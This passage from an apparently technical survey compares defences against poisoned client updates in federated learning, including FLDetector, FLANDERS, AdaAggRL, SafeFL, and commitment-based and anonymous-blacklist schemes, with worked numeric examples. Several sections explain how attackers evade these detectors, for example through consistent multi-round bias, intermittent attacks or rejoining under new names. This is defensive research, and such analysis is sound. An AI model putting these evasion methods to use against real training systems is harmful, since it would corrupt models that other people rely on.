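Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler versions to see whether the Hessian was necessary. One scored clients by the length of their updates, and the other predicted that each client would repeat its gradient from the previous round. Under the untargeted attack on MNIST with Krum, these versions classified 8% and 11% of clients correctly, compared with 100% for the full method. Against the scaled backdoor on CIFAR-10, however, the length-based version classified at least 96% correctly, so a norm bound would probably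 have been enough there.

FLDetector made more mistakes when the server used plain averaging, because attackers then distort the combined gradient and, with it, the Hessian that the server uses for every client. Under the scaling attack, the false positive rate reached 0.20 on FEMNIST and 0.22 on MNIST. On MNIST the detector also missed three of the 28 attackers (11%). These three kept the backdoor's success rate at 99.6% after the server had removed the others. FLDetector therefore still needs a robust aggregation rule.

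The "A Little Is Enough" attack was hard to detect on CIFAR-10 even with the median. The detector flagged about 11 of the 72 honest clients (15%) and missed two of the 28 attackers. The median withstood those two, and accuracy was 64.3%. In further CIFAR-10 tests, detection began to worsen when more than 20 of the 100 clients used this attack, or more than 30 used the untargeted one.

Pausing did not let attackers escape detection if they had been active for long enough. Zhang and colleagues tested clients that attacked for 50 rounds out of every 100, starting in round 50. The attackers' scores rose quickly, and the server could identify them around round 60. When the attack stopped, their scores fell back to about the same level as honest clients' scores, because each score covers only the last ten rounds.

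### Updates as a time series

FLDetector derives its prediction from the curvature of the loss. In *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023) instead let the server learn from recent rounds how clients' models usually change. To check that honest models are more predictable, they followed one honest and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds and measured how much information each model contained about the next. The honest client's models contained more of this information under all four attacks, though the evidence was weakest for the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

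Their filter, FLANDERS, places the models of all $m$ selected clients side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$. It assumes that each matrix follows from the previous one:

$$\Theta_t \approx A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

The matrix $A$ describes how parameters influence one another, and $B$ does the same for clients. The server fits both to the last few rounds by least squares, adjusting one while holding the other fixed. Because $A$ has an entry for every pair of parameters, the server uses a random sample of 500. It scores each client by the squared distance between its predicted and actual models, keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and ignores the rest for that round.

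In an example with one parameter, $A = 0.8$ and no influence between clients, three clients sent 4.0, 4.2 and 3.8 in the last round, so the server predicts 3.2, 3.36 and 3.04. They now send 3.2, 3.4 and 9.0. The first two scores are close to zero and the third is 35.5, so the server discards the third client's model.

If the server kept the 9.0 in its records, it would predict 7.2 for this client in the next round. The attacker could then send 9.0 again and score only 3.2, whereas an honest 2.4 would score 23. FLANDERS therefore replaces a rejected model in the records, for example with the current global model. If the global model is 3.2, the next prediction is 2.56, and a repeated 9.0 scores 41. An honest 2.4 scores 0.03, so a client that returns to honest behaviour can contribute again immediately.

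### Attackers that change every round

FLDetector averages each client's scores over ten rounds and removes clients permanently, which makes sense if the same clients are malicious throughout. Gabrielli and colleagues criticise this assumption because an attacker may compromise an honest client at any time. In their experiments, the attacker controlled a new random subset of the 100 clients each round. With 20% malicious clients, each client attacks in about two of any ten rounds, so the ten-round averages are nearly the same for all clients.

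FLDetector did no better than chance in this setting. Its precision, the share of flagged clients that were malicious, was 0.18 to 0.22 on four image datasets. FLANDERS identified every attacker without a false positive under three of the four attacks. With 80% malicious clients, it did so under all four, and on MNIST it raised the accuracy of plain averaging from 11–21% to 75–84%.

The comparison favours FLANDERS in two ways. First, the malicious clients change in every round, but an attacker that has taken over a hospital's computer has little reason to give it up so soon, though one with thousands of phones could let them take turns. Second, the server flagged exactly as many clients as were malicious, a number that is normally unknown. This follows from the results for both methods, where precision equals recall (the share of malicious clients that the method flags) in every reported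 case. If the server sets $k$ too high, it has to accept some attackers, and if it sets $k$ too low, it has to reject honest clients.

When 20% of clients used an optimisation-based untargeted attack, FLANDERS had a precision of only 0.13 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Flagging clients at random would have given 0.20. On CIFAR-10, its precision was 0.58. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that the same attack was easy to detect when 80% of clients used it because attackers who control most clients move their models much further from the honest ones.

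Both methods need the same clients to take part often. If the server selects 20 of 100 clients at random, only about four will have taken part in the previous round too. For the others, FLANDERS has no prediction and measures the distance to the global model instead. In a deployment with millions of phones, this applies to almost every client. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that the filter then becomes a heuristic similar to Krum, and they recommend it mainly for groups of tens to hundreds of organisations.

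### Guessing the data behind an update

An honest client's gradients change as the model learns, but its data usually stay similar. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) therefore introduces AdaAggRL, which tries to infer a client's data from its updates and check whether the data remain stable. The first step is gradient inversion. The server generates 16 random images with labels and calculates the gradient they would produce, then adjusts the images over 30 steps to make this gradient match the client's update more closely.

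A pretrained network converts the resulting images into lists of features. The server compares these using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance $d$ between two distributions, and converts each distance into a similarity:

$$S = 2\cos\big(\tanh(d/2)\big) - 1$$

This is 1 for identical distributions and falls towards 0.08 as they move apart. The server calculates three such values for each client:

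- its current data compared with its own earlier data,
- its current data compared with the average of all participating clients, and
- its earlier data compared with that average.

A fourth value measures how well the artificial images reproduce the client's gradient, since a poor reconstruction makes the other three unreliable.

The server combines these values into a score for each client. It learns the weight of each value and the threshold for exclusion by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and adjusts them according to a reward. The reward is how much the global model's loss falls in simulated training with attackers. Each exclusion adds 1 to the client's record $h$, and each accepted round subtracts 1, to a minimum of zero. The server divides the client's weight by $\lambda^{h}$. With $\lambda = 2$, a client that has been excluded three times and then accepted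 once has $h = 2$ and counts for a quarter of its normal weight.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaAggRL with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the global model's accuracy stayed between 74.5% and 75.8% under four untargeted attacks. One of these attacks itself used reinforcement learning to find updates that harm the model. Under that attack, accuracy was about 9% with Krum, the median or norm clipping, and 64.5% with FLTrust, which needs clean data on the server.

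Stability alone did not identify every attacker. Under an attack that amplifies its updates, the data inferred for malicious clients could differ from normal data in the same way every round. These clients scored well when compared with their own past, and the defence performed worse when Wang and colleagues removed the two comparisons with the average. However, those comparisons again penalise honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learned weights can compensate by giving the average less importance when clients' data differ greatly.

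Gradient inversion is also a privacy attack that secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues limit the number of steps and do not aim for accurate images, but their method still requires the server to learn something about each client's data.

### Later retests

In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested FLDetector on five image datasets as a comparison for their own method, SafeFL. They made 30% of clients malicious and kept the same attackers throughout, as FLDetector assumes. In their version, the server ignored flagged clients for one round instead of removing them. The table shows the share of clients that FLDetector classified correctly. The Trim attack is untargeted, and in the combined attacks different malicious clients used different methods.

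| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 65% | 63% | 59% | 68% |
| Trim | 99% | 96% | 93% | 79% | 83% |
| Scaled backdoor | 94% | 100% | 90% | 79% | 84% |
| Distributed backdoor | 90% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 87% |
| Trim and distributed | 91% | 87% | 89% | 70% | 84% |
| Scaled and distributed | 70% | 69% | 88% | 75% | 83% |

FLDetector still did well against single attacks on the three datasets from the original paper. But against a combination of two backdoors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did no better than a server that flagged nobody. Such a server would classify 70% of clients correctly under attack and 100% without one.

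Without any attack, FLDetector rejected between 32% and 48% of honest clients per round on average. The original paper's detection results include only runs with attackers, so they could not reveal this problem. One likely cause is the rescaling of the scores, which makes small differences between honest clients look as large as those caused by an attack. The exclusions also affected the model, which reached 41% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet without an attack when using FLDetector, compared with 54% when using the better version of SafeFL. Before relying on the detector, a server can check for this problem by testing it on clients known to be honest.

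Different training settings may explain part of the decline. Dou and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.001 in the original experiments. Larger steps make a gradient harder to predict from an estimated Hessian.

Some of the retest's figures are also inconsistent. The reported accuracies match a malicious share of 30% only if the columns for false positives and missed attackers are swapped. One version of SafeFL keeps only clients whose loss is at or below the median, so it should reject about half of them in every round. Yet its reported accuracy is 92% to 99% when all clients are honest.

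In SafeFL, the server records the first 25 or 30 global models and constructs 100 artificial training examples that would move the model along the same path. It then tests each client's model on these examples, on the assumption that malicious models will have unusual losses. The version that groups clients by their losses classified at least 94% of clients correctly in every test by Dou and colleagues. Lesaignoux and colleagues retested SafeFL in 2026 on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. SafeFL was the weakest of the defences they compared, and its detection accuracy fell below 70% under most attacks when few clients were malicious.

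## Which manipulations pass the cross-round checks?

FLDetector and FLANDERS flag clients whose updates the server could not have predicted from earlier rounds. They rely on honest training producing updates that follow a pattern, so a manipulated update that follows the same pattern can pass.

Falsified data are the clearest case of a manipulation that passes. A client that chooses a false dataset at the start and trains on it correctly satisfies FLDetector's equation as well as any honest client does, and would also pass a proof of training. In the example with the losses $(w-a_i)^2$, the server exactly predicted the updates of a client with $a_i = 10$. Those updates would be the same whether the 10 came from a hospital's unusual patients or from invented records. In a mimic attack, a client that always copies the same honest client sends updates that are as consistent across rounds as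 that client's.

The checks can therefore catch only manipulations that change from round to round in ways that training would not. The protection this gives depends on what an attacker loses by avoiding such changes.

### Attackers that know the detector

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector against clients that knew about it. On CIFAR-10, 28 of 100 clients planted the scaled backdoor while trying to keep their updates close to what the server would predict. The more weight they gave to staying close, the more often FLDetector misclassified clients. The backdoor's success rate still stayed low, because updates closer to the prediction had less effect on the model.

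This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on one dataset, with the median as the aggregation rule. The scaled backdoor normally multiplies updates by 100, so restraining it weakens it far more than it would weaken an attack that works with small updates. Dou and colleagues later tested FLDetector against an untargeted attack that they call adaptive, with 30% of clients malicious. The detector classified between 75% and 85% of clients correctly on their five datasets, compared with the 70% it would have classified correctly by flagging no one. Under this attack, the global model's accuracy was 80% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96% and 77% with the same detector and no attack.

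Dou and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of clients that FLDetector classified correctly.

| Malicious clients | Trim attack | Scaled backdoor | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% | 96% | 90% |
| 20% | 95% | 98% | 80% |
| 30% | 96% | 100% | 70% |
| 40% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

The detector helped in the middle of this range but did harm when there were no malicious clients. At 40%, it still detected the untargeted attack but began to miss the backdoor.

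Uneven data had a less regular effect. Both groups set the unevenness with a parameter $q$, which runs from 0.1, where all clients' data have the same distribution, to 1, where each class belongs to its own group of clients. Zhang and colleagues found that detection on CIFAR-10 worsened once $q$ passed a threshold that varied by attack. Even then, the global model was about as accurate as without the detector, or more accurate, and backdoors succeeded much less often. In the retest by Dou and colleagues, detection of the Trim attack improved from 89% at $q = 0.1$ to 100% at $q = 0.9$. Detection of the scaled backdoor rose from 86% to 100% at $q = 0.5$, then fell to 92%. Some of the weakest results in the retest therefore came from identically distributed data, which FLDetector's theorem assumes.

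### Pushing the same way every round

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents an attack that, unlike most earlier ones, keeps its manipulation consistent throughout training. The attack defeated eight defences, including FLDetector, which Gong had also worked on.

Earlier untargeted attacks choose the most damaging update for each round separately. Xie and colleagues examined two of them on MNIST and found that each round's malicious updates often partly undid those of the previous round. In one attack, more than 35% of the coordinates of the malicious updates reversed direction from one round to the next throughout training. In the other, more than 40% did so during roughly the last 1,500 rounds. In the new attack, the fake clients push the model in the same direction every round. A defence may remove most of the push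 in any one round, but the remainder accumulates, like the bias of 0.2 that grew to 80 after 400 rounds.

FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent with their earlier ones. These fake clients send consistent updates, so FLDetector classified all of them as honest on all five datasets. The following table shows the share of MNIST test images that the global model misclassified. Random guessing among the ten digits would misclassify 90%.

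| Defence | No attack | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.13% | 75.28% |
| Median | 4.72% | 86.49% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.14% | 88.73% |
| Norm bound | 2.33% | 90.26% |
| FLTrust | 3.43% | 88.65% |
| FLAME | 2.86% | 88.59% |
| FLCert | 3.34% | 88.06% |
| FLDetector | 4.72% | 90.02% |

FLAME groups clients by the angles between their models and drops suspicious groups. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. FLAME was most robust on a dataset of shopping records, where the error rose only from 12.25% to 28.09%.

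FLDetector failed even though it had enough data, since Xie and colleagues had every client take part in all 300 rounds of the detection phase. The server then removed the clients it had flagged and trained a new model with median aggregation, selecting 10% of the remaining clients in each round.

In the same experiments, adding FLDetector made two older attacks, Min-Sum and the closely related Min-Max, far more damaging. With the median alone, they raised the error on MNIST to only 6.28% and 8.52%, respectively. With FLDetector in front of the median, the error was 99.65% and 95.21%, probably because the detector had removed so many honest clients that the attackers were in the majority. Xie and colleagues gave both attacks access to every honest client's update, which few real attackers would have, but a detector that misclassifies clients can still do more harm than using no detector.

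### How many fake clients are realistic?

The main experiments added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so "20% fake clients" means one participant in six. Xie and colleagues also tried smaller numbers on CIFAR-10. With 60 fake clients (5%), the attack still defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose study of production systems the opening section described, consider much smaller shares of attacker-controlled clients realistic and tested 0.01%. That share of 1,200 genuine clients is about a tenth of a client, so the experiments of Xie and colleagues do not cover this case. The two studies also assume different attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues count real phones that an attacker has to take over, while Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead simulate phones on a laptop.

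Whether the attack works on a large scale depends on the size of the service and how it admits clients. In an app with 10,000 users that lets anyone join, an attacker would need 500 simulated phones to control 5% of clients. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, the attacker would need 50 million. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is harder against a group of hospitals or banks, which usually verifies its members before training starts. But these groups are small, and one compromised hospital among twenty already makes up 5%.

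### Does the result hold for other defences?

The eight defences did not include SafeguardSGD or momentum with centred clipping, an important omission because both were designed for a bias that persists over time. SafeguardSGD adds up each client's gradients across rounds, so the total for a client that always pushes in the same direction should drift furthest. This might not have stopped the attack, because honest clients with uneven data also drift apart, and a server that selects only a tenth of the clients per round has a tenth as many gradients from each client to add up.

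Xie and colleagues did test three new defences designed for their attack:

- One flagged clients whose updates changed direction too rarely over several rounds.
- Another flagged clients whose updates resembled one another too closely.
- The last limited how far the global model could move from its starting point over the whole of training.

The first two detected the fake clients only until those clients varied their updates. The limit on the model's total movement reduced the error but left it high, because the server could shorten the movement but not correct its direction. None of the three compared the clients' accumulated updates.

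*XFED* (2026) presents a different attack and compares it with several others. It retested the one by Xie and colleagues, again with 20% fake clients, and found much weaker effects. The next table shows by how many percentage points the consistent attack reduced accuracy in each study.

| Defence | MNIST, Xie and colleagues | MNIST, *XFED* | CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, *XFED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
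| Multi-Krum | 73 | 5 | 55 | 3 |
| Median | 82 | 8 | 56 | 38 |
| Trimmed mean | 87 | 14 | 55 | 51 |
| FLTrust | 85 | 7 | 54 | 6 |
| FLAME | 86 | 4 | 43 | 9 |

The length of training may explain much of the difference. Xie and colleagues trained for 10,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, while the *XFED* experiment ran for 255, and an attack that works by accumulation needs time. The models also differed, and the *XFED* experiment used 50 clients with identically distributed data. Researchers introducing a new attack also have little reason to tune rival attacks carefully. In a larger simulation on handwritten characters, where the server selected 500 of 50,000 clients per round, the consistent attack caused a 20-point loss under Multi-Krum and a 6-point loss under FLAME.

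This retest included FoolsGold but not FLDetector. In its original form, FoolsGold adds up each client's past updates and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in similar directions, so it is closer to an accumulated-gradient safeguard than any of the eight earlier defences. It lost between 3 and 11 points across the datasets under the consistent attack, which suggests that comparing totals can help. However, its performance varied erratically with the number of attackers and was poor when there were only a few.

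*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites the attack as a reason for defences to use information from several rounds. FLDetector already used such information, so that alone is not enough unless the server also looks for the right signs of manipulation.

Short experiments can make a defence look safer than it is. In 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues tested their verifiable filter against six attacks, but not this one, and trained for only 10 to 30 rounds, which would have given a slow attack little time to build up. *DROP* (2025) followed several backdoor defences for 200 rounds and found that some, including FLAME, suppressed a backdoor at first but less reliably later. Because an operator may stop training at any round, a defence that works only for a while is not dependable.

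### Attacking only now and then

An attacker can also hide by behaving honestly most of the time. FLDetector caught clients that alternated between 50 rounds of attack and 50 of honest behaviour. However, it averages its scores over ten rounds, so shorter attacks are harder to detect.

With the earlier group of nine honest clients, whose prediction errors are between 0.2 and 0.6, an attacker with an error of 3.2 scores 0.47 if it attacks every round, and the highest honest score is 0.09. If it attacks in only one of ten rounds and has an error of 0.4 in the others, its score falls to 0.137. The honest client with the largest errors then scores 0.144, so the server would suspect that client more than the attacker.

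This disguise greatly weakens an untargeted attack, because the attacker gives up nine tenths of its influence. A backdoor can need much less influence, since one unbounded update was enough for the lasting backdoor on barred 7s. A cross-round check that needs several rounds of evidence should therefore come with a limit on what a client can do in one round.

At the beginning of training, the server has no history to check updates against. Zhang and colleagues found that starting FLDetector before round 50 made it slightly less accurate, although it still removed most attackers. If the detector works, damage from the first 50 rounds does not last, because the server removes the clients it has flagged and restarts training. *GShield* (2025) instead learns what normal updates look like during an initial phase in which it assumes that no client is malicious. If an attacker is active in that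 phase, GShield learns its updates as normal too. In the first rounds of SafeFL, the method of Dou and colleagues, the server groups the clients' models and uses only the largest group, so malicious clients can be present as long as the honest clients form that group.

### Clients without a past

In a large deployment, most clients never build up a history. Suppose a million phones take part and the server picks 500 at random in each of 2,000 rounds. Each phone takes part once on average, but about 37% are never selected, another 37% are selected once, and only 26% send a second update that the server could compare with the first. The two updates are usually hundreds of rounds apart. FLDetector estimates the curvature of the loss from the last ten changes in the model, so its estimate is of little use for a change that took several hundred rounds. Xie and colleagues ran the detector with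 full participation, which would be impossible here.

A reputation score needs less information because the server stores only one number per client. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server judges each round by the quality of the resulting model. It lowers the reputation of every client that took part in a bad round, raises it after good rounds, and selects clients with a high reputation more often. Honest clients lose some reputation when they share a round with an attacker but should recover it, whereas attackers spoil every round they join.

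Identifying attackers by how often they appear in bad rounds works best when attackers are rare. If the server picks ten clients per round, an honest client shares about 9% of its rounds with an attacker when 1% of clients are malicious, and about 87% when 20% are. If attackers ruin every round they join, honest clients in the 20% case take part in almost as many bad rounds as attackers do, and the server needs a long record to distinguish them.

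Every client in this system also starts with the highest possible reputation, so an attacker that has lost its reputation can restore it by rejoining under a new name. In *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025) call these attackers reconnecting malicious clients and note that they can return with a different attack. Rejoining also resets the other checks, because FLDetector has no earlier gradient from which to predict the newcomer's next one and SafeguardSGD starts the newcomer's total at zero. Szeląg and colleagues propose tying each client to a cryptographic identity, which helps only where an attacker cannot easily obtain another.

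A server could make new clients wait before their updates count, or start them with a low reputation. Both measures would also reduce honest newcomers' contributions, and in the deployment with a million phones, almost every client is a newcomer.

### Honest clients that look inconsistent

An honest client can also look inconsistent if its data change. FLDetector assumes that a client's data stay the same, but a hospital may buy a new scanner and a phone's owner may start writing in another language. In the one-parameter example, a client with $a_i = 1$ sends 6 at $w = 4$, and the server predicts 4.4 for $w = 3.2$. If the client's data change before the second update so that $a_i = 10$, it sends −13.6 instead. The error is 18, compared with 3.2 for the attacker that reverses its gradient. The client is as predictable as before in the next round, but the server may already have removed it.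 FLDetector's experiments gave each client a fixed dataset, so they do not show how often this would happen.

Even without such a change, FLDetector flagged many honest clients when Dou and colleagues ran it with no attackers. In the same runs, FLAME also flagged many honest clients, between 35% and 44%, even though it does not use clients' history. DeepSight, another detector, flagged at most 8%.

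The harm from such mistakes depends on how the server treats flagged clients. FLDetector could permanently remove an honest hospital with a new scanner. Dou and colleagues argue for ignoring flagged clients for only one round, because malicious clients may attack in some rounds and not in others, and because permanent removal could exclude honest clients. However, this also lets a caught attacker try again in the next round.

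## Can rounds be linked when updates or clients are hidden?

A cross-round check requires a record of what each client sent in earlier rounds, which secure aggregation and anonymity are designed to hide. Under secure aggregation, the server has no earlier gradients from individual clients for FLDetector's predictions and no per-client totals for SafeguardSGD's comparisons. Anonymity removes the identity the server would use to link those gradients or totals to a client.

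Protocols that hide updates are also designed to make rounds hard to link. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026), each client uses a pseudorandom function, with a new input each round, to split its update between two servers. Shares from different rounds therefore look unrelated, so neither server can determine from its shares whether a client has repeated or reversed its last update.

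### What the sums give away

Fresh randomness protects the shares, but a server that collects enough sums can still work out individual clients' values. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that secure aggregation's guarantees cover only one round at a time. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 12, 7 and 30, and their values hardly change from round to round. If A and B take part in one round, A and C in the next, and B and C in a third, the server learns the sums 19, 42 and 37. It can then calculate A's value as (19 + 42 − 37)/2 = 12 and find the other two by subtraction.

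To prevent this, the server can restrict which clients it selects together. If A and B only take part as a pair, the server can learn at most their sum, however many rounds it observes. *Securing Secure Aggregation* extends this to groups of $T$ clients, and the server skips a round if too few are available.

The attack works best when clients' contributions are stable over time, and cross-round checks rely on the same stability. A defence can also use the overlaps between groups to find malicious clients. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions one such method, FedGT, which applies ideas from group testing under secure aggregation. But the more precisely a server can isolate an attacker from group sums, the more it learns about honest clients.

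### Comparing two commitments

Commitments offer a way to compare updates without collecting them. Suppose the server knows which client it is dealing with but cannot read its updates, and keeps the client's Pedersen commitments from the last round. For parameter $j$ in round $t$, the commitment is $c_{t,j} = g^{x_{t,j}}h^{r_{t,j}}$. Dividing the new commitment by the old one gives

$$\frac{c_{t,j}}{c_{t-1,j}} = g^{\,x_{t,j}-x_{t-1,j}}\;h^{\,r_{t,j}-r_{t-1,j}}$$

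which is a commitment to the change in that parameter. The client then proves in zero knowledge that it can open all these quotients and that

$$\sum_{j}\left(x_{t,j}-x_{t-1,j}\right)^2 \le D^2$$

where $D$ is the largest change the server allows. RoFL's proof of an $L_2$ bound would work here without alteration.

In the toy group from the discussion of Pedersen commitments ($g = 2$, $h = 8$, modulo 23), the client committed to 5 with $r = 10$, which gave 4. It now commits to 7 with $r = 3$, which gives 9. The quotient 9/4 is 8 modulo 23, which equals $g^2h^4$, a commitment to the difference of 2. If the client had reused $r = 10$, the quotient would have been $g^2$, and anyone could have found the 2 by trying small numbers. The client therefore needs a new random number every round and must also store the old one.

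A server could run the prediction step of FLDetector this way. The predicted change in a client's gradient depends only on the global models and the combined gradients, which the server knows. If the server also divides the quotient by $g$ raised to the predicted change, it gets a commitment to the prediction error. In the earlier one-parameter example, the honest client's error was 0 and the reversing client's was 3.2, so if the error limit were 1, only the honest client could produce a valid proof.

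The detector would lose some of its strengths. FLDetector judges each client's error relative to other clients' errors, but the proof needs a limit that the server sets in advance. The server would also have to estimate the Hessian from plain averages, which are all that secure aggregation provides, and FLDetector made more mistakes with plain averaging.

A limit on how much a client's updates change between rounds also does nothing against a client that pushes the model in the same direction every round, since its updates hardly differ. To counter this attack, the server could multiply a client's commitments from all rounds to get a commitment to the client's running total, then require a proof that this total is close to the average of all clients' totals. This would apply SafeguardSGD's idea to hidden updates but, like SafeguardSGD, would handle honest clients with unusual data poorly.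 Attackers could also shift the average.

### How close published systems come

No published system appears to prove such a relation between two hidden updates. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has clients prove that their models are close to a reference model in both direction and distance. The server trains the reference model on its own clean data, so the test doesn't use a client's history and puts clients with unusual data at a disadvantage. One version of George and colleagues' PoCoFL framework refers to the model a client committed to when it last took part, but it publishes the new update.

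*ZK-HybridFL* comes closest. It wants to catch lazy clients that resubmit an old model instead of training. Its commitments contain no random number, so the same model always produces the same commitment, and a program on the system's ledger discards the duplicate. A tiny amount of noise is enough to change the commitment. In an extended version, the client therefore also proves that the distance between its successive models lies within a range:

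$$L_t \le \|W_t - W_{t-1}\| \le B_t$$

A client must move its model by at most 1.8 times the median distance in the previous round, and by at least a fifth of that limit. If the median was 1, the client must move its model by between 0.36 and 1.8. The client also proves that its model now responds differently to 400 public examples. The cosine similarity between the old and new averages of the network's internal activations must not exceed a threshold, which was 0.98 in the experiments.

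The security argument for the lower limit holds only if the client copies its most recent model. If honest steps have length 1, a client can resubmit its model from two rounds ago with a little noise. That model is about 1 away from last round's, so the client can prove that it moved far enough. A client that replays old models every round soon has only near-copies in its history, so it fails the test. A client that alternates between training and replaying could still pass unless the server also compared its model with older commitments.

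In a simulation with 15 clients, five of them faulty, the two added proofs rejected 481 of the 500 updates that the faulty clients had disguised as legitimate. The similarity test would also reject about one in twenty honest updates if the similarities are distributed as in the previous round, because its threshold is the 95th percentile of that round's similarities.

The distance proof does not protect privacy in *ZK-HybridFL*, because clients also publish their models and anyone could calculate the distance directly. Under secure aggregation, clients would have to prove the same relation between hidden values. Their commitments would also need fresh random numbers, so a replayed update would have a different commitment each time and only the distance proof could detect it.

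### Proving that the server ran the check

Instead of hiding updates from the server, Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, let it see them and make it prove that it filtered them correctly. Their method, CustodianFL, uses the past as an alarm:

1. The server calculates the cosine similarity between each client's new model and the last global model.
2. It also compares the new model with the one it last accepted from the same client.
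3. If every similarity is at least $\gamma$, it averages all the models as usual.
4. If any similarity is lower, it measures every model's distance from the last global model and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances.
5. It removes every model whose distance exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$ and averages the others.

The first round has no history, so the server always runs the test across clients and uses Multi-Krum to build a reference model. If a client's last accepted model is too old, the server relies on the global model alone.

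Han and colleagues call the removal step a three-sigma rule, after the convention that values more than three standard deviations from the mean are outliers, but they adopted $\lambda = 0.5$ because it worked best in their experiments. It worked best because the group was small. An extreme value also inflates the standard deviation, so none of ten values can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations above the mean. If four of the ten clients are malicious and equally far out, they lie only about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

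Suppose nine honest models are at distances 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 from the global model, and the attacker's is at 29. The mean is 3.8 and the standard deviation 8.9. The server keeps the attacker's model with $\lambda = 3$, where the cut-off is 30.4, but removes it with $\lambda = 0.5$, where the cut-off is 8.2. If the tenth client is instead honest and at distance 1.0, the cut-off with $\lambda = 0.5$ falls to 1.06, and the server removes three of the ten honest clients. For normally distributed distances, the server would remove an expected 31% of honest clients with $\lambda = 0.5$, compared with 0.1% with $\lambda = 3$. The alarm therefore must not go off when there is no attack.

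With $\gamma = 0.5$ the alarm should rarely be triggered by mistake, but it can also miss a great deal. A similarity below 0.5 means that the model has turned by more than 60 degrees, which requires a change at least 87% as long as the model itself. If the model has length 100 and honest updates have length 1, even an update of length 30 can turn it by only about 17 degrees. Large changes are common early in training, but a backdoor planted in an almost finished model might not trigger the alarm. The later test can also miss attacks, because a model's distance from the global model is just the length of its update. An attacker that sends the honest average multiplied by −0.5 would therefore look like the least suspicious client.

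To save computation, the server calculates all these measures on the second-to-last layer only, which in one tested network contains 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. An attacker that changes only the other layers would not change any score. Han and colleagues offer a variant for attackers that know the defence, which uses the whole model but no longer compares rounds. Because attackers also receive the global model and could tailor their updates to it, the variant replaces the stored references with a Multi-Krum estimate from the current round.

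The tests were small, mostly with 10 clients and at most 100. The main attacks were random weights, all-zero weights, flipped labels and a backdoored model meant to replace the global one. With four malicious clients out of ten, the alarm had a success rate of at least 93% at $\gamma = 0.5$, and the global model's accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. None of these attacks was designed to add a small bias in the same direction every round.

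The zero-knowledge proof shows clients that the server computed the similarities and distances correctly and applied the cut-off, without revealing their models to one another. It does not verify how clients obtained their models, so it remains valid even if a client trained on false labels and stayed below the cut-off. The models are also the server's private input, and the published design does not have clients commit to them first, so a dishonest server could run the filter correctly on models that no client sent. Lesaignoux and colleagues prevent this by requiring the server's proof to refer to commitments that the clients have published themselves.

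### Banning a client without knowing its name

When clients are anonymous, a server can still reject a bad update, but the same client can return in the next round under a new pseudonym. Lu, Cui and Lu (2026), in *WhiteCloak*, add a blacklist to ACORN that follows a client across pseudonyms. It works as follows:

1. **Enrolment.** The client registers with an issuer, which checks its real identity so that nobody can register twice. The issuer signs a commitment to the client's ID $i$.
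2. **New pseudonym.** In each round, the client picks a random number $\xi$ and calculates its pseudonym $P = F_i(\xi)$, where $F$ is a pseudorandom function that uses the ID as its key. It sends $P$ and $\xi$.
3. **Admission.** The client proves in zero knowledge that the issuer signed its ID, that the same ID produced $P$, and that this ID did not produce any pseudonym on the blacklist.
4. **Blacklisting.** If the client's update fails ACORN's checks, the server leaves it out of the sum and records the pair $(P, \xi)$.

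Suppose a client used $\xi = 3$, got the pseudonym 58 and was blacklisted. In the next round it uses $\xi = 9$ and gets 21. Nobody else can tell that 58 and 21 belong to the same client. But to be admitted, the client would have to prove that its ID does not turn 3 into 58, which is false.

Honest clients can also break a rule by accident, so the blacklist has several levels. A client's first fault puts it on level 1, and only the $q$-th bars it from taking part. When the server records a fault, the client can state its current level to speed up the search, and a client that understates it goes straight to the top level. Bans can expire, and clients can appeal by proving their innocence. The operator can raise $q$ if the false positive rate exceeds a target. An attacker therefore gets $q$ attempts, though each rejected update stays out of the sum.

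Some secure aggregation protocols reuse the same keys for masks over many rounds. To remove a bad update, the server must then know which old pseudonym the client used when it set up its keys, but revealing this would link the rounds. Lu and colleagues let each client create an extra pseudonym just for this purpose and prove that this pseudonym belongs to the same ID as the keys and is not on the blacklist. The server removes the masks of any client that cannot prove this. The extra pseudonym stays separate from the one under which the client sent its update.

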